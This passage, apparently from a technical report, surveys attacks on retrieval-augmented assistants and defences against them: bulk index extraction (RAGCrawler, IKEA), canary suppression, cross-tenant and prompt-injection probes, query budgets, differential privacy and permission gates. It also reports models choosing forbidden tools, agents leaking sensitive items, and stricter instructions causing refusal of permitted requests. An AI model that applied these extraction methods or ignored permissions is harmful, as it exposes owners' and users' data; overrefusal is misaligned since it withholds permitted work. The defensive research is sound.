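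In the second, more informative test, the team built a substitute assistant from the stolen answers and asked it about 2,000 questions on each of three collections. The version built from RAGCrawler's material answered 38 to 53% of them and declined the rest. Its answers had a similarity of 0.59 to 0.70 to the original system's. After 1,000 queries, the copy would therefore be a poor rival service but still of some use. The version built from IKEA's answers on the scientific papers answered only 2%, although IKEA had retrieved 51% of the collection. The material IKEA retrieved evidently lacked the information needed to answer the test questions.

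### An index of a million chunks

Nearly all the high percentages come from tiny indexes. Jiang and colleagues used 100 chunks, while Di Maio and colleagues and Coşğun and colleagues used 1,000. In their largest test, Yao and colleagues used 2,000 documents from two collections. The LeakDojo tests used a large index of emails, but their 200 queries per attack couldn't cover more than 0.3% of it.

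At ten chunks per query, 1,000 queries can return at most 10,000 chunks, which is 1% of a million-chunk index, however well the attacker chooses his questions.

If RAGCrawler needed the same number of queries per chunk as it did on the small samples, copying 70% of a million-chunk index would take between 568,000 and 4 million queries. At the price Yao and colleagues quote for Google's Vertex AI Search, $20 per 1,000 requests, those queries would cost between about $11,000 and $81,000. Sent one at a time, at ten seconds each, they would take from two months to more than a year. An attacker with many accounts could finish sooner if the operator's limits allowed it.

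The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Yao and colleagues checked that their samples had the same mix of subjects as the full collections, but a sample has fewer documents on each subject. In a sample of 1,000 of the 171,300 COVID-19 papers, a question about one drug may have three good matches, and the other seven results will be papers on something else. In the full collection, hundreds of papers may match, and the attacker needs a precise question to retrieve any particular one. This would make a large index harder to copy than the scaling suggests. But a richer index also gives better answers, with more names and facts to build the next question on. A run against the full collection would settle much of this, but it would take a long time, since even random draws would need about 20,600 queries to retrieve 70% of the papers.

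Copying an index would take fewer requests if the system retrieved more chunks per request. If each request passed 150 chunks to the generator, the upper limit in Microsoft's cost example, random draws would cover 70% of a million chunks in about 8,000 requests. The generator would still have to reproduce the chunks in its answers, and 150 chunks of 800 tokens come to 120,000 tokens, far more than an ordinary answer contains.

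Size makes a large index harder to copy in full, but it protects individual parts much less. Few attackers need the whole index. If a rival wants the 5,000 chunks on one product line and can keep his questions on that subject, the same scaling gives 2,840 to 20,200 queries to copy 70% of them, whether the rest of the index holds ten thousand chunks or a million. Many real indexes are also small. A custom assistant with a few uploaded manuals may well have fewer than 1,000 chunks, so the published results apply to it fairly directly.

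## Limiting and detecting bulk extraction

RAGCrawler sends only ordinary questions. Yao and colleagues had a language model screen them for hostile intent, and it flagged 1.07%. They argue that the malicious pattern lies in the whole series, so a filter that judges one query at a time can't find it. A support worker might ask "Which valve does pump P3 use?", but the same question could be the 600th in a plan to copy every manual.

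If the operator only blocks flagged queries, the attacker loses about 11 of every 1,000. If the operator instead suspended the account at the first flag, the attacker would lose it at about the 93rd query on average. But if the detector also flagged 0.5% of honest questions, a support worker who asks 40 questions a day would lose her account after about a week.

### What a query budget buys

A query budget works even when every question looks innocent, because it limits how much an account can retrieve. The shortest time in which an attacker can retrieve a whole index, in days, is

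N / (k × q × a)

where N is the number of chunks, k the number returned per query, q the daily query limit per account and a the number of accounts. Suppose the heat-pump company's index grows to 50,000 chunks, with k = 10 and a limit of 100 queries a day. One account needs at least 50 days, and ten accounts need five. Halving k doubles both figures.

Real attacks take longer because their queries return overlapping results. The last column of the table is based on the number of queries per chunk that RAGCrawler needed on samples of 1,000 documents, which may be different for a larger index.

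| Accounts | Whole index, no overlap | 70% of the index, random draws | 70% of the index, RAGCrawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 days | 60 days | 284 to 2,020 days |
| 10 | 5 days | 6 days | 28 to 202 days |
| 100 | half a day | 14 hours | 3 to 20 days |

The same limit would do little to protect an index of 1,000 chunks, where a single account could reach 70% in 6 to 40 days. It also does nothing to protect a single salary record, which an attacker can retrieve with one query.

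A limit on requests can miss most of the retrieval in an agentic system. In Microsoft's cost example, each request passes a maximum of 150 chunks to the model. At that maximum, 100 requests could return 15,000 chunks, and one account could go through the whole index in four days. Limiting the number of different chunks an account retrieves avoids this. It should also bother honest users less, because a support worker keeps returning to the same faults and pages.

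### Fees, many accounts and heavy users

Query fees at current prices deter few attackers. At $20 per 1,000 requests, the price that Yao and colleagues quote for Google's search service, the 28,400 to 202,000 queries behind the table's last column cost about $570 to $4,040. If the collection cost $100,000 to build, the fee would have to be $0.50 to $3.52 per query to make copying as expensive as building. A support worker's 40 questions a day would then cost her employer $20 to $141.

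Per-account budgets are less effective when one person can use several accounts. A company can limit each employee to one account on an internal assistant, but a thief with several employees' passwords gets several budgets. On a public help page where anyone can register with an email address, an attacker may be able to create a hundred accounts with little effort or money. The operator can instead tie the budget to something harder to obtain in bulk, such as a customer contract or a payment card.

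A daily limit also restricts legitimate users more than attackers. An attacker can spread queries over months, but a worker dealing with a faulty batch of pumps needs answers that afternoon. If she asks one question every five minutes for eight hours, she uses 96 queries, nearly the whole daily allowance. If an agent runs three searches per request and the limit counts searches, she gets only 33 requests. A looser daily limit with a tighter monthly one suits her better. A limit of 200 queries a day and 1,000 a month allows her five very busy days, while a single account would need at least five months to retrieve all 50,000 chunks.

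### Looking at the whole sequence

The operator knows something the attacker has to guess, which is exactly which chunks each query returned. From this record a detector could calculate how much of the index an account has seen and how fast that share is growing. Three signals seem useful:

- **Breadth of topics.** A support worker for one product line might touch five subjects out of forty, while someone copying the index has to reach all of them.
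- **Rate of new chunks.** A worker's questions increasingly return chunks she has already seen. An efficient extraction attack keeps finding new ones, at least until it has most of the index.
- **Similarity to past queries.** People rephrase a question when the first answer disappoints them. RAGCrawler discards any question too close to an earlier one, so its history would contain almost no near-repeats. The Interrogation Attack on single documents leaves the opposite trace, with thirty queries that all start with the same summary.

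Similar methods exist in other fields, but published tests on retrieval systems have mostly covered filters for single queries or answers. PRADA, a 2019 detector by Mika Juuti and colleagues, is designed to detect model theft, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs and trains a copy on its outputs. It measures the distances between an account's queries and raises an alarm when their distribution differs from that of honest users' queries. Another method, query provenance analysis, examines how queries relate to earlier ones. Yao and colleagues consider it promising but have not tested it on retrieval.

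Detection methods borrowed from work on image classifiers need some adjustment to catch bulk extraction. Attacks that try to fool an image classifier often send many slightly altered copies of one picture, so detectors for them look for near-duplicates. A detector for bulk extraction needs to flag queries that are spread too evenly across subjects. An attacker with ten accounts can hide this pattern by giving each account its own subjects, so that each looks like a specialist's, unless the operator can link the accounts.

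False alarms are the other difficulty, since an auditor or a new employee may also read widely. Suppose 5 of 5,000 accounts are copying the index, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags four or five attackers and about 50 honest users. Because most flagged users are honest, a smaller budget or a call from the account manager is more sensible than a ban.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, point out that leakage often becomes detectable only after an attacker has a substantial part of the collection. A budget should therefore be used alongside detection, because it limits how much the attacker can take before there are enough queries to detect the attack.

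### Canaries and watermarks

A canary is a planted text whose appearance elsewhere reveals copying. The company could add documents about accessories that don't exist, each with an invented part number. If one turns up in a rival's assistant, the rival almost certainly took it from the company's index. An attacker who has retrieved a share s of the index has at least one of c canaries with probability

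1 − (1 − s)^c

if he is as likely to retrieve a canary as any other chunk. With ten canaries and 5% coverage the chance is 40%, and with fifty it is 92%. The canary should be a fact, since an attack like RAGCrawler collects facts in new wording. It also has to be harmless, because an honest customer may get it in an answer. An invented pressure limit would be dangerous.

Canary documents help detect theft after it has happened, while CanaryRAG, a system by Xie and colleagues, looks for copying as the model writes its answer. It adds random strings, called canaries, to the retrieved chunks before the generator reads them. An ordinary answer would not need to include these strings, so a canary in the output suggests that the model is copying the chunks. The system holds back each piece of the answer until it has checked the next and stops as soon as it finds a canary.

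An attacker who knows about the canaries may try to suppress them. CanaryRAG therefore also runs the model in parallel on a modified query that requires it to output the canary. If the canary is missing from this second output, the user's message has probably interfered with the instructions. The method leaves the index and retriever unchanged but runs the generator twice per question. Xie and colleagues report much lower chunk recovery than with earlier defences and a negligible effect on response time.

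CanaryRAG is designed to catch copying, so the ordinary questions used by RAGCrawler and IKEA should normally go undetected. Xie and colleagues treat this kind of leakage as a different problem because the answers resemble the original documents much less. They also advise against putting highly confidential material, such as trade-secret algorithms, into any RAG system, because a system can't be useful without disclosing some information.

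Watermarks mark the wording of real documents. The Ward method of Jovanović and colleagues, for example, does this by favouring certain words. Ward's tests put the owner's documents directly into the suspect index, but a thief who collects answers has text that one generator has already reworded, and the thief's own assistant rewords it again. Surviving both rewordings would be a harder test for the watermark. Even if it survived, it would give the owner evidence for a lawsuit but wouldn't have prevented the copying.

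### RAGFort

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed *RAGFort* specifically to defend against the copying of a whole index. They note that an attack can spread by collecting more detail on one topic or by moving to neighbouring topics. Summaries hinder the first, and strict similarity thresholds hinder the second. These defences are hard to combine because a good summary draws on several chunks, while a strict threshold leaves only a few.

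To test whether whole topics and the details within them both matter, researchers removed up to 60% of the entries from three collections, built an assistant from the remainder and measured its accuracy. This simulates a thief who has copied everything except the protected entries. Removing only whole topics, or only details within topics, lowered accuracy only to a limited extent, while removing both made the assistant much less accurate.

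RAGFort is designed to produce this effect in a working system. It groups the chunks by topic and trains a new embedding model to place chunks on the same topic close together and chunks on different topics far apart. It then rebuilds the index with these embeddings, so a question on one topic is less likely to retrieve chunks from another. During answering, a small model proposes each word and a stronger model can replace it. The replacement rule is designed to lower the probability of sensitive text while limiting how often the stronger model intervenes.

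Li and colleagues report that RAGFort cuts the share of entries that attackers recover by more than half compared with earlier defences, while answer quality stays high. It requires changes to both the index and the generator, and Xie and colleagues object that it only makes copying harder and can't identify who is doing it. Separating topics also works best against an attacker who follows links from one answer to the next, because one who already has a list of the company's products can ask about each directly.

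### What the noise in differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. It adds randomness so that no single document has much influence on what the system outputs. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two indexes D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

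A small ε (the privacy budget) means that the output would be almost equally likely without the document, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

Koga, Wu and colleagues apply this to single answers in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (2024). Their system retrieves up to 50 documents and gives each to a separate copy of the model. The copies vote on the next word, and the system adds noise when choosing among the most popular words. Removing a document changes at most one vote, and the noise hides that change. To use less of the privacy budget, the system takes a private vote only when the copies seem to disagree with what the model would write without documents.

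The method therefore needs repetition in the index. An answer supported by 35 of 50 documents wins despite the noise, but a valve number that appears in one manual gets one vote and almost certainly loses. Koga and colleagues therefore left questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents out of their two general-knowledge tests. With OPT (1.3B), a small language model, their system answered 48% of one set of trivia questions correctly at ε = 5, 57% at ε = 10 and 61% at ε = 40. The method beat a model without retrieval mostly at ε = 10 and above.

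Other designs need a somewhat smaller privacy budget but improve accuracy little. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), by Tang, Flemings and colleagues, describes a system that writes 80 draft answers, one per document, and passes on only keywords that many drafts share. On one question set, the system's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) was 25.2 at ε = 8, compared with 21.7 without retrieval. At ε = 1, retrieval generally gave no gain.

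These values of ε are large. In *From One Query to Many*, a critical survey of these methods, Zhang (2026) notes that ε = 10 allows an output to be about 22,000 times as likely with a document as without it. Under Zhang's bound, a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most 2.7% of indexed documents at ε = 1, but up to 99.996% at ε = 10. Real attacks were far less successful than this limit allows. In two evaluations at ε = 10, their AUC was 0.45 to 0.53, about the same as guessing. These results apply only to the attacks and collections tested, and the guarantee itself is much weaker than they suggest.

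### How queries use up the budget

Each answer uses more of the privacy budget. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, so 100 answers at ε = 10 give a total of ε = 1,000. Zhang calculates that tighter accounting reduces the total by less than 0.001 at such settings.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the total privacy loss by giving each document its own privacy budget. A query uses up budget only for the documents it retrieves, and the system stops using a document once its budget runs out. In the main tests, each document could contribute to only one answer. With a total ε of 10 for 100 questions, the method beat a model without retrieval in most cases. Adding up the privacy loss of separate answers required a total ε above 1,000 for similar quality.

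The drawback is that popular documents disappear first. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to one query in 100 has a 50% chance of lasting about 70 queries, while one relevant to a quarter of queries usually lasts fewer than three. If a user repeats a question, perhaps only the first answer will be good. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as source material, which would help without using extra budget.

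An attacker could also exploit the retirement of documents. If each query uses 50 documents, as in some of these tests, 1,000 queries that share no documents would retire an entire index of 50,000. The attacker might get little private text, but the model would have nothing left to retrieve for honest users. Such a system still needs a query limit.

The alternative is to use the privacy budget once, before anyone asks a question. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DP-SynRAG. It groups documents by keywords and has a model rewrite each group as one synthetic text, with enough noise that no single document determines the wording. The assistant searches only these texts, so the total privacy loss stays at ε = 10 however many questions follow. The table gives the accuracy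 of Phi-4-mini, one of three small models tested.

| Collection | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | DP-SynRAG, ε = 10 in total | Noise per answer, ε = 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented medical records | 0% | 87.0% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Film preferences | 22.6% | 67.8% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| Quiz questions | 65.7% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 85.1% |

The total in the last column reaches about 10,000 for the 1,000 medical questions. When Mori and colleagues held the total at 20, the method that adds noise to every answer failed completely by the twentieth query.

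The synthetic texts also protected patients' names. In 100 attack queries on the medical records, Phi-4-mini disclosed a full name 85 times with ordinary RAG and 1.25 times on average with DP-SynRAG. But the synthetic texts lost rare facts. Accuracy was 79% for diseases that appeared in more than 150 documents and under 1% for those in 30 or fewer. Mori and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a system that reliably answered questions about a rare disease would reveal that the records included a patient with it.

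### Where the guarantee stops

The published guarantees cover one document, but a patient may have many records. Zhang shows that for someone with twenty records, ε = 10 per document gives a general bound of ε = 200 for the person, which is a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee for answers also fails if the assistant shows its sources, because a link to a patient's letter proves that the letter is in the index, however much noise was added to the answer. Many products show such links by default.

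Differential privacy also doesn't protect the collection as a whole. An attacker can copy every synthetic text in DP-SynRAG's index without breaking the guarantee, because the guarantee covers the individual documents used to generate those texts. That suits a hospital whose main concern is its patients, but not the heat-pump company, which wants to keep a rival from taking its manuals. The rival can copy whatever the synthetic texts contain, while a customer can't find the pressure limit that appears in only one chunk.

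## Retrieval scope: relevance, permission and purpose

A query's retrieval scope is the set of chunks it may draw on. Query budgets and differential privacy don't determine this scope, and many leaks happen because a system searches a wider scope than its owner intended.

### Four sets behind one question

Suppose the heat-pump company's support desk uses an assistant that searches the index of 1,000 chunks. The assistant logs in with its own credential, a service account that can read the manuals and the personnel files, because the personnel department uses the same assistant. When a support worker asks why a pump stops after ten minutes, four sets matter:

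| Set | Contents | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| What the index holds | Manuals, personnel files, finance files | 1,000 |
| What the assistant's credential can read | Manuals, personnel files | 960 |
| What the support worker may read | Manuals | 900 |
| What her question needs | Passages on the thermal cut-out | about 3 |

If the developer adds no other check, the user's query can draw on 960 chunks, although she is permitted to read only 900 of them and needs about three. The database log would show nothing unusual, because the service account is authorized to read the 60 personnel chunks.

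Here each set lies inside the one above it, but that isn't always so. The credential might also give access to mailboxes that the index doesn't cover, or a question might need a chunk that the worker may not read. For example, she might ask which valve fits the pump and what the company pays for it, when the first answer is in the manuals and the second is in finance files she may not read. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on agents that query company databases, notes that a simple document filter doesn't handle such partly authorised questions, and recommends checking permissions outside the model and before the query runs. The assistant can then answer the question about the valve and respond to the one about the price as if the index held no price.

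### The gap between relevance and authorisation

A retriever's ranking ignores whether the user may read a chunk, which depends on facts such as her department. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap, and write secure retrieval as

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the document collection, q the query, u the user and θ a minimum relevance. P is the access policy, which returns permit or deny for each pair of user and document. An ordinary retriever applies only the first condition.

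The gap between relevance and permission does the most harm when a query seeks sensitive information. If a worker asks about a colleague's pay, the best match in the index is the colleague's salary record, so a better retriever makes the leak more likely.

With a relevance threshold, as in the formula, the system can check relevance and permission in either order, because the same chunks pass both. With top-k retrieval, the order matters. If k is ten, checking permission first returns the ten best chunks that the user may read, while ranking first returns only the readable chunks among the ten best overall, which may be fewer than ten.

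### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose the support worker asks what the company pays for weekend call-outs. Four manual chunks give the rates, and they rank 3rd, 9th, 14th and 22nd among the 960 chunks the credential gives access to. The other eight chunks in the top ten are personnel chunks with individual salaries.

| Method | The search returns | The generator receives | Chunks on call-out rates |
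|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 personnel, 2 manual | 8 personnel, 2 manual | 2 of 4 |
| Filter after ranking | 8 personnel, 2 manual | 2 manual | 2 of 4 |
| Filter before ranking | 10 manual | 10 manual | 4 of 4 |

Filtering after ranking keeps the salaries away from the generator, but the worker gets only half of the passages she is entitled to. The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than the answer needs. Here the system would have to fetch 70 chunks to be sure of ten permitted ones, because 60 are forbidden. In an index shared by hundreds of customers, almost every chunk is forbidden to any one customer, so the number of candidates needed for the same guarantee approaches the size of the index.

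Arceo and Narsing measured this on a database that can filter only after the search, fetching five times as many candidates as needed. The search found all of the top five permitted results in an index of 100 chunks, but only 10% of them with 1,000 chunks, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search found them all at every size. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of access control for agents' long-term memory, filtering after ranking did not worsen the results, because each search fetched 20 items and encountered only eight irrelevant ones. Without a filter, forbidden items turned up in 82% of that study's 100,000 model inputs, and the searches found less of the evidence that users were entitled to, probably because the forbidden items took its place.

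Filtering after ranking is the most common approach, according to OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a guide from an open-source permission system. It is easy to add to an existing search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it as insufficient alone, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk, and only a single filter keeps it from the model. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a bug in an application's own filter leaked data between customers in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, while a database that enforced the access rule itself leaked nothing.

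Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, cite a much worse result from one test, in which fetching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts chunks that left the database, since a working filter would have removed them before they reached the model. Even a working filter can leak information indirectly. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, reconstructed hidden records and approximate document text from three widely used databases that run a query over all the data and remove forbidden results afterwards.

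A company can also keep separate indexes for separate groups, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes as strong enough for the most sensitive material. A document that three departments share then needs either three copies or a search that merges several indexes. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes some newer designs that build the policy into the embeddings, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy.

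All of these methods depend on correct labels. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) tested a fixed gate that faithfully applied its policy to documents labelled by a language model. The resulting access lists matched the intended ones as little as 23% of the time. On cases derived from US health-privacy rules, the most accurate version still allowed 11 of 20 prohibited disclosures. The company should therefore take permissions from the system where the file is stored instead of using a model to guess them from the text.

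### Three departments on one server

Arceo and Narsing built their access checks into OGX, an open-source server for AI agents formerly known as Llama Stack, and presented the results in May 2026. They invented three tenants, finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each. Tenants share a system but may not see each other's data. The researchers sent each version of the system 300 legitimate queries, 300 cross-tenant probes (such as a finance user asking for engineering documents) and 90 probes containing prompt injections.

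The four versions differed in whether the search had a permission check, which the team calls a gate, and in whether the agent's loop of searching and answering ran in the user's own software or on the server. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one chunk from another department.

Without the gate, 98% to 100% of the cross-tenant probes leaked. With it, none did. The injection probes gave the same result with the gate and a milder one without it:

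| Version | Injection probes that leaked | Median time for a legitimate query |
|---|---|---|
| User's software, no gate | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3.6 s |
| User's software, gate | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server, no gate | 56 of 90 (62%) | 7.5 s |
| Server, gate | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

Plain questions caused leaks more often than injections did. Arceo and Narsing attribute the leaks to ordinary relevance ranking, and the injected instructions probably made those queries match the documents less closely. An operator who tests only with hostile-looking prompts could underestimate the leakage.

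The gate compares the user's attributes, such as team and role, with those of the document store, and refuses access unless a rule allows it. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the login server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the right store about five, and evaluating the rule less than one. A call to the outside language model takes three to seven seconds, so the differences between gated and ungated versions in the table mostly reflect how fast that model responded.

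Running the loop on the server took about three seconds longer and made no difference to the leak rate once the gate was on. But it prevents users who tamper with their own software from skipping the gated search and calling an ungated one.

The design should produce the zeros in the table if its assumptions hold, so the test mainly confirms that the team built it correctly. The design assumes that the login system identifies each user's department correctly, that nobody can change a document's ownership label, and that the database applies the filters it receives. The threat model excludes a compromised server, an insider who runs the infrastructure, and timing leaks, so it doesn't cover Espiritu and Cash's results. The test also used a mock login and assigned each document to exactly one department. Real permissions overlap, go out of date and contain mistakes, and the experiment doesn't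 show how well the gate works under those conditions.

### The confused deputy

The leaks in the ungated versions follow a pattern named in Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX, and the compiler had permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, BILL, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

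Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing only the name BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, including any added later. The compiler's code was correct when first written, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler wider rights. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It holds some rights from the user and some from the system, and has no way to indicate which to use when it opens a file.

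A retrieval assistant with a service account is in the same position. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the agent version with a set R of permissions, in which a pair (a, b) means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, for administrative work, and it runs the query with its own permissions.

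Taken literally, this definition would forbid some useful services. A bank customer can't move money between banks herself, but she may ask a payment service to do it. In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo (2026) asks whether the user was entitled to cause the action, even if she couldn't perform it directly. The payment is legitimate delegation if the customer was entitled to order it. The compiler's statistics file is also harmless, because the compiler writes it on its own account and the user didn't choose the target. The write to the billing file is a case of the confused deputy, because the user named the target and had no right to cause the write.

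The heat-pump company might let the support worker check whether a customer's warranty is still valid without letting her read the customer's contract. If the assistant puts the whole contract into the generator's input to answer her, the output may include the price and bank details along with the warranty date. A separate function that returns only "valid" or "expired" can run the check she is allowed to request without disclosing anything else from the contract.

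### Why a search needs authorisation

Developers commonly make an agent ask permission before it sends money or deletes a file, and let it search freely. The argument for treating a search like any other action has five steps:

1. The assistant can read a protected chunk only because someone gave its credential the right to do so. A search of protected documents therefore uses authority.
2. The assistant searches on a user's behalf, and what it finds can reach that user.
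3. A program acting for someone shouldn't use its own rights to get that person something they aren't entitled to.
4. Neither the wording of the query nor the credential shows what the user is entitled to. Only a comparison of the user's rights with the chunks does.
5. The system must therefore make that comparison for each search, as it would for a payment.

The measurements of copying and of ordinary questions give little reason to rely on a model not repeating text it has read, and Arceo and Narsing assume that it may leak anything it receives. The claim that the text can reach the user is still the easiest to dispute, since a model might read a salary record and never mention it. The rule about acting for someone comes from Hardy, with an exception for delegation from Gallo.

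Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that checks would still be needed even if nobody could trick a model with injected text. Suppose one agent reads the manuals, another reads the finance files, and a third combines the results for the manager. The system has to determine whether each read was permitted, whether the manager may see the combination, and what to do with the figures already retrieved if she loses her finance rights halfway through. It cannot settle these matters with a single check when she logs in.

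### "Reading changes nothing"

One objection is that a wrong search leaves the index unchanged, whereas a wrong payment costs money and a wrong deletion destroys a file.

Secrecy lost through reading cannot be restored. Access-control theory has long had separate rules for reading. Tallam recounts that the Bell-LaPadula model of 1973 bars people with a low clearance from reading highly classified files, and has a separate rule for writing. In an assistant, a retrieved chunk may also stay in the conversation history after the search ends, and in agentic retrieval it shapes the next query.

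The objection does support a lighter check. A manual that the company publishes on its website needs no check, and for everything else, an automatic rule that takes less than a millisecond to evaluate is enough.

### "The model can be told the rules"

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that listing a user's permissions in the model's instructions and telling it to respect them is not enough, because "prompts describe intent; they do not enforce authority". If the search has given the model executive pay or merger papers that the user isn't allowed to see, access control has already failed.

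*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well models obey a permission list, though for tools instead of documents. The test gave three models 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool was a forbidden one. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. With an explicit list of permitted tools and a ban on all others, the rate was 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a program outside the model hid the forbidden tools, the rate was zero for all three.

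These rates probably overstate the risk for some models, because the main test forced the model to choose a tool every time. Uppala also tested the models when they could decline, giving them only the written list and a request that no permitted tool could satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 13%. The models are also small or well behind today's strongest ones, and a newer model may follow the list more reliably.

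A safeguard that fails even occasionally is a poor basis for access control, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 4% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. Listing what is permitted also uses many tokens. Uppala estimates that naming 500 permitted tools takes about 25,000 tokens per request, and an index may hold far more than 500 documents.

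Stricter instructions can make a model refuse permitted requests. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that had to write database queries within the limits of a user's role, and the models that leaked less also tended to refuse more requests that the role allowed. A filter outside the model avoids this trade-off wherever the permissions are correct and cover the request.

### Permitted, but not needed

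A permission filter reduces the support worker's scope from 960 chunks to 900, but her question needs only three. Siu and colleagues treat action alignment, the requirement that each action serve the task, as a separate property. In their example, a cooking assistant asked to suggest recipes has no reason to query the user's medical records, but a permission check would allow the query because the user may read her own records.

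Models cannot yet reliably judge what information a task needs. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent gathers material that its user is allowed to read and sends a message to someone else. Each task included four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see, such as the lowest price the company would accept in a negotiation. The nine models tested disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1, which leaked least often, passed on only 53% of the necessary items, while Grok-3, which leaked most often, passed on 95%.

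Fu and colleagues measured what the agents disclosed but not what they searched, and a language model judged the messages. Newer models may do better, although in these tests neither larger models nor more reasoning solved the problem. The results bear on retrieval because an agent can't disclose an item that its search never fetched. Limiting the search to what the task needs would remove many of the model's decisions about what to disclose.

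### A file shared too widely by mistake

Suppose someone in the personnel department saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open. The support worker asks about weekend pay, and the assistant quotes the spreadsheet. Every check passes, because P(u, d) is "permit". There is also no confused deputy by Siu and colleagues' definition, since she could have opened the file herself.

An AI assistant makes people more likely to find sensitive files they already have permission to open. A spreadsheet in an obscure folder may go unread for years, but a search by meaning can return it to the first person who asks a related question. Microsoft states that its Copilot assistant shows users only company data they have permission to view. But Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns companies not to assume that existing permissions are correct, because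 users may discover sensitive files through Copilot. It adds that an intruder with one stolen account can use AI to search every document that account can reach.

The policy P records the permissions the owner set, which may differ from those the owner intended. No filter can correct that, so the company has to find and fix the sharing error. Limiting retrieval by task would still help in part. It would block access to a pay folder for a question about a pump fault, but would have to allow it for a question about weekend pay.

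Fixing the error may not take effect at once. Microsoft points out that permission changes may not immediately reach an outside tool's own copy of the files. If the copy updates once a day, the assistant could keep quoting the spreadsheet for up to 24 hours after the owner restricts access to the folder. A system that checks permissions in the original store at each request has no such delay in the check itself.

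### Entitled to each document, but not to all of them

The formula for secure retrieval correctly allows each search by a customer who is copying all the company's manuals, but it fails to stop the copying because it checks documents one at a time. The company's real rule applies to the whole set.

To express this, the policy needs to take the user's history into account. If H is the set of chunks that the user has already retrieved, a rule could permit a new chunk d only while

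|H ∪ {d}| ≤ b

where b is the largest number of different chunks the customer may collect. As with other per-account budgets, a second account starts afresh, with an empty H.

Researchers have paid little attention to attackers who have legitimate access, and only 16 of the 118 papers on RAG defences in the survey by Liu and colleagues considered them. The survey's experiment shows why a system may need a rule on copying as well as a rule on reading, because its attackers could retrieve documents that they had no right to quote. An output filter that removed matching eight-word strings cut copied 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker with three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts when Qwen3-8B was the generator.

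### Harmless documents that together reveal a secret

Suppose the company's purchase of a rival is still secret. One manual page lists the rival's valve as an approved spare part. Another gives the rival's warehouse as the address for returns from next spring. A third reserves a range of part numbers that matches the rival's catalogue. The support worker may read all three pages, and none is confidential, but an agent that combines them could infer the purchase, which she isn't entitled to know about.

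Tallam calls this aggregation inference and finds no single mechanism that resolves it. Listing the forbidden combinations in advance isn't practical, because the 900 manual chunks form 404,550 pairs and about 121 million groups of three, and the list would also have to account for what the user already knows. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents could identify people by combining other available information with cues that don't identify anyone on their own.

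Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether models can recognise such combinations as they form. They divided facts among several agents, so that one might know customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Together, these facts could show that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. An attacking model questioned the agents one by one. With two of the three models tested, agents that only reasoned before answering blocked 31% to 39% of the sensitive queries. When the agents also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted, they blocked 89% to 97%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 65–76% to 53–62%. When the agents instead shared their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% and succeeded on 66% to 70% of harmless tasks.

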